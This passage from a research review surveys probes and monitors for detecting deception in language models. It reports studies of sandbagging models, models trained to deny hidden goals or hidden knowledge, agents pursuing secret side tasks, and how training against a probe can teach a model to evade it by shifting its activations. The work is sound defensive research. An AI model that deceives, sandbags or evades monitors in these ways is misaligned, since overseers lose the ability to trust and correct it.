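| Leader mismatch | List of possible answers | Only if the correct answer led | Only if the correct answer led | A late switch to refusing, but no hidden answer | Only if the old answer still leads in some layer |
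| Truth probe | True and false statements, and the claim in the reply | If the model represents its answer as false | If the truth direction survives the instruction to lie | Nothing to check unless the reply makes a claim | If the model represents its new answer as false |
| Deception probe | Honest and deceptive examples | If the examples resemble it | If the examples resemble it | False denials of knowledge | Doubtful, since the model may not represent itself as hiding anything |
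| Follow-up probe | Deceptive examples and a suitable question | If the model can recognise that it gave way | If the model can recognise the lie | False denials and evasions | Only if the model can recognise that it still has the knowledge |

### Following an answer through the layers

Lee and Yoshinaga come closest to testing the leader-mismatch design in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*. They asked six small models whether statements were true or false and used the logit lens to follow six words ("True", "Yes", "Correct" and their opposites) through the layers. A small neural network then used these readings to predict whether each statement was true. They trained it on five topics, such as cities and scientific facts, and tested it on a sixth.

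In Llama-3.1-8B, the network was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the model's own answers and 90.5% for a probe on the full hidden state. The lens readings therefore contain nearly as much usable information as the hidden state, but they improve very little on the model's own answers. The gain was much larger in Llama-3.2-1B, where the model scored 50.8% and the network 73.9%. This may be because the small model leans heavily towards one of the two words, which would bring its accuracy down to chance even if its logits still separated true statements from false ones. The small model could instead be overwriting correct answers often, but bias is the simpler explanation.

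The 8B result also provides little evidence about late reversals, because the best version of the network used only layers 0 to 20 of 32. The gap between "True" and "False" was narrower and less stable for wrong answers, which suggests uncertainty. A model that lies about a well-known fact may not show this uncertainty.

Lee and Yoshinaga found that "True" tends to rise earlier than "False" regardless of the model's final answer. A leader-mismatch detector could therefore flag a model whenever it correctly rejects a false statement. It would also flag shifted sums and translations, whose readings change late for harmless reasons.

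The detector would also miss some harmful changes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions in a test correctly, but only 48.1% of them when each prompt began by saying that the user meant to do harm. Features for detecting harm and for refusal interacted to lower attention to the correct option, so the attention heads that normally fetch it did not. Steering against a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The 48.1% is close to what guessing would give, which fits a model that fails to retrieve the answer better than one that retrieves it and then picks the opposite. The detector would therefore find no correct leading answer at the final position to compare with the output.

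### From one kind of deception to another

A deception probe's performance depends heavily on the prompts used to train it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%.

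They then tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies. The standard prompt pair ("Pretend you are a deceptive person" or an honest one) gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Other probes targeted particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, and choosing the best of these for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

The last figure overestimates what a monitor could achieve, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe by its score on the test data, and the best of many probes would look good partly by luck. To check this, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time (chance would be about 6%). They also generated new datasets for 16 known kinds of deception. The probe meant for each kind beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among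 the best three in only 8. So matching the probe to the deception helps, but less reliably than one would expect from the 0.797.

The standard probe raised false alarms on many harmless pieces of fiction. In another test, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe responds when a model departs from what its role calls for, even if it does so by telling the truth.

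*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, collects lies that differ in their subject and in the model's reason for telling them. Cooney and colleagues report that earlier detectors performed near chance in many of its settings. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai tested more types of probe on four parts of the benchmark. The table gives AUROCs for their basic linear probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths, alongside a ceiling from probes trained on half of the same dataset.

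| What the model lies about | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The bottom row is the closest of the four to refusal, because the model falsely denies having dangerous knowledge. The AUROC of 0.13 is still informative, since reversing the scores would give 0.87, but the same reversal would turn the 0.84 in the top row into 0.16. Using this probe on both would therefore require knowing which kind of lie the model was telling. Kretschmar and colleagues had earlier found the same reversal in Llama-3.3-70B, with an AUROC of 0.12, so it is probably not specific to one model.

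Neither more elaborate probes nor sparse-autoencoder features fixed the problem. The high ceilings are also weaker evidence of deception detection than they seem, because replies that admit to hazardous knowledge use different words from replies that deny it. A probe trained on the same dataset could separate them by wording alone.

Detectors transfer better when they are trained on lies that the model told without instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* compares scenarios in which the prompt tells Llama-3.1-70B to deceive with scenarios in which the prompt only gives it an incentive. Probes trained on the uninstructed lies detected instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999, while probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on uninstructed ones. When probes trained on instructed lies also had to name the type of deception, they correctly labelled only 16%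 of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions, though they recognised almost all honest replies.

Part of the asymmetry may arise because one of the instructed prompts contains an order to deceive, which makes them easy to tell apart. The study also found little sign of uninstructed deception before the reply began. A probe trained and tested at the last prompt token scored 0.604, compared with 0.981 on the reply tokens. A detector that reads only the end of the prompt, the position used in most lens studies, would therefore miss most of these lies.

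### Models that researchers trained to deceive

Prompted lies are convenient to study, but a monitor would mainly have to detect deception that came from training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Some sandbagged (hid their abilities) in a simple way, underperforming on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others were harmless but could have odd habits meant to confuse detectors. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompts and deception probes.

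The blue team classified only one of the five correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one sandbagger. The probes did better than this suggests, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also gave false alarms on harmless models with habits such as overusing double negatives. The team had trouble setting thresholds and couldn't tell which readings to trust. When it was allowed to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed, because a single worked example restored the hidden ability. It still classified only two of the five correctly, because the same training sometimes improved harmless models too.

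Such experiments also depend on whether the model is really lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might still represent it as blue, might have come to represent it as green, or might only have learned to produce the words. Cooney and colleagues tried to rule out the last two possibilities by training 13 reasoning models to keep secrets that appear in their written reasoning. One model treats the user as female and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does, then denies it in its answer.

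They compared four detectors on these models and on prompted lies: the follow-up probe, the standard deception probe, a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a separate language model that judges the written reasoning and the reply. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

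| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The judge of written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

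The deception probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it usually ranked lies above honest replies. Its balanced accuracy was near chance because the threshold, set on ordinary requests, was in the wrong place. For example, a detector that caught 5% of lies and passed 99% of honest replies would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52. A better threshold would help, but choosing one requires labelled examples of the behaviour the monitor is supposed to discover.

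The probes also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of training, the deception probe still did little better than chance, so it doesn't seem suited to this kind of lie. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline.

### The strongest case for a general detector

*Telling FIBS* reports much better results, partly on the same models. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, half of them containing a falsehood. In nearly all of these, the conversation or a well-known fact shows that the statement is false, so the labels don't depend on which model reads the conversation. Most conversations end with a follow-up question, which may be answered honestly or dishonestly whether or not the first reply was honest. A probe therefore can't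 succeed just by learning that "No" is a lie.

They trained four types of probe on six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the network's depth. The probes ranged from simple linear ones to a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. They tested the probes on agents that used software tools to do a job for a user. Some agents also had instructions to complete a hidden task. After each step, the probe read the activations that followed a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"

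On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. On another set, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. These differences are small, but they grow when false alarms have to be rare. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps by a large Qwen model than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did. Performance was still improving when Hollinsworth and colleagues reached the full training set. (Some commercial monitors might have done better, but their providers blocked many of the requests.)

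The probes also worked where the text alone doesn't settle whether the model is lying:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| False answers on politically sensitive questions | at least 98% in all but the smallest model |
| Denying a hidden goal, five of eight trained models | 90.4–99.7% |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender, two models | 81% and 83% |
| Denying deliberate failure at maths, one model | 63% |

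The political result is relevant to censorship, where the search for an overwritten answer had found little. But Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only answers that a judge rated as almost fully truthful or almost fully deceptive, and a monitor would also have to handle half-truths.

Seven of the eight models with hidden goals came from Cooney and colleagues, whose follow-up probe had a median AUROC of only 0.75 on trained lies. More training data may explain the improvement, but much of it seems to come from asking the question in a useful way. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a baseline with no probe, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to an admission and a denial in answer to the follow-up. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the most complex probe. For these secrets, the model's output probabilities were about as useful for detection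 as its hidden layers.

In another test, which is close to sycophancy, the model received a hint that pointed away from the answer it had given ten times out of ten without one. In most models, the more complex probes almost perfectly separated replies that followed the hint from replies that kept the original answer. Here too, the baseline without a probe did about as well for Qwen3.5-9B and larger models. The two groups also differ in whether they agree with the hint, so a probe could succeed by checking for agreement. Including cases in which the hint supports the original answer would show whether it does.

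All of this could happen without the model overwriting an answer. The first reply is part of the prompt by the time of the follow-up question, so the model might detect that "hydrogen" is wrong when it processes that reply, even if it never computed "helium" while generating it.

A matching weakness of the design is that it can only find what the model recognises. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to paying business customers but behave normally with free users. When business customers asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a 2% false alarm rate, but when free users asked, it caught only 2% of them. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that doesn't represent itself as having the goal. They offer a similar explanation for the maths model, because the AUROC on its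 denials rose from 63% to 93% once the conversation included an example of its deliberate failures.

Unlearning could be hard to detect for the same reason. An unlearned model that gives a wrong answer may have no representation of itself as concealing anything. Other tools may work better for unlearning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual MLP neurons before and after unlearning and concluded that most of the methods they tested hide hazardous knowledge through mechanisms similar to a backdoor. But this comparison requires the original model, and it tests the model as a whole rather than a single answer.

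### How many alarms would be right

Most answers from a deployed model are presumably honest, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are deceptive, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

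Suppose 1% of a model's 10,000 answers are deceptive, and the detector flags 80% of the deceptive answers and 5% of the honest ones. It then flags 80 of the 100 deceptive answers and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 14% of the answers it flags are deceptive.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
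| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 10 | 89% |

If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, 10,000 answers will include about 10 deceptive ones. A detector that catches 8 of them with a 1% false-alarm rate will also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms will be correct. The AUROC alone doesn't show these figures.

Small errors in setting the threshold also matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. In the example above, the probe would miss about 27 deceptive answers instead of 4.

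For agents, the false alarm rate also depends on whether you count per step or per task. Hollinsworth and colleagues count per step. If an honest task had 50 steps and the errors were independent, a 1% rate per step would give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. They found that keeping false alarms down on long tasks required a more specific question, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" This worked well in a test built around hidden side tasks, but someone monitoring an agent in ordinary use wouldn't know which question to ask.

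A detector that is usually wrong when it flags an answer can still be useful. In the first example, a reviewer who reads the 575 flagged answers finds 80 deceptive ones, whereas 575 answers picked at random would contain about 6. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that detectors can help auditors as one tool among several, from a "strong hope", that detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far beyond current methods.

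### One general detector or several specific ones

Natarajan and colleagues recommend deciding which kinds of deception matter most and building a probe for each. Moustafa and colleagues suggest adding a component that chooses the right probe for each conversation. The reversed scores on hazardous knowledge support this idea, but the component would have to identify the kind of deception before any probe had detected it.

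The alternative is to run all the probes and raise an alarm if any one of them fires, which increases the number of false alarms. With $k$ independent probes, each with a false-alarm rate of $f$, the combined rate is

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

If four probes, one for each behaviour, each flagged 5% of honest answers, together they would flag 18.5%, or about 1,836 in the example. Even if they caught all 100 deceptive answers, only 5% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each probe would have to flag less than about 1.3% of honest answers, and at that threshold each would catch fewer deceptive answers.

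Requiring two probes to agree has the opposite effect. If each caught 80% of the deceptive answers with 5% false alarms and their errors were independent, both would flag 64 deceptive answers and about 25 honest ones, so 72% of the alarms would be right. Real probes' errors are unlikely to be independent. In one group of six probes that Natarajan and colleagues built for different kinds of deception, including evasion and white lies, the scores were correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. Such probes would add few false alarms to a combined alarm but catch few additional lies, and agreement between them would add little evidence that an answer was deceptive.

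Whether a single probe can learn several kinds of deception is still unclear. Moustafa and colleagues found that training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations did not give the best result on any of their four tests, but Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a much broader mixture generalised well. Moustafa and colleagues used only 1,000 examples from their collection, far fewer than Hollinsworth and colleagues, who also used newer models, more complex probes and follow-up questions. Truth probes have also transferred unevenly to sycophancy, performing near chance in one study and quite well in another.

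A broad follow-up probe currently looks like the best starting point for detecting false statements, including sycophantic ones, with narrower probes for cases where it is known to fail. A probe for falsehoods is probably the wrong tool for unlearning and for safety refusals that make no false claim.

### Training against the detector

A detector that works well on a finished model may stop working if developers use it to train the next one. Suppose a developer lowers a model's reward whenever a probe's score exceeds 1.5, and a certain lie scores 2.0. The model can avoid the penalty by telling the truth, or by telling the same lie with activations shifted along the probe's direction so that the score falls by slightly more than 0.5. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so this shift might hardly affect the reply, and the reward would be the same for both solutions. The title of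 Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) names both outcomes.

Neither Cooney and colleagues nor Hollinsworth and colleagues trained models to evade their probes, so their results are for models under no pressure to hide. Cooney and colleagues call such training an important next step. Evasion is a concern because, in the sandbagging audit, even fairly crude habits such as double negatives caused false alarms and seemed to disrupt probe training. Natarajan and colleagues also warn that publishing detection methods could help someone train a model to avoid them.

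Developers could reduce the risk by using a detector only to monitor a model and never to reward it. But repeatedly discarding the models it flags would still favour those that deceive without being flagged. Keeping another detector out of both training and selection would provide some check, though two similar probes might miss the same deception.

### Monitors in production

The main alternative to reading a model's activations is reading its written reasoning, which may be getting less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, thinks this makes monitors that read activations more urgent.

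*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning activations into text. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. A better description allows a more accurate rebuild. Unlike with a deception probe, nobody has to specify the behaviour beforehand. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a description can be plausible without being correct, and the researchers used other methods to check their findings.

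According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.
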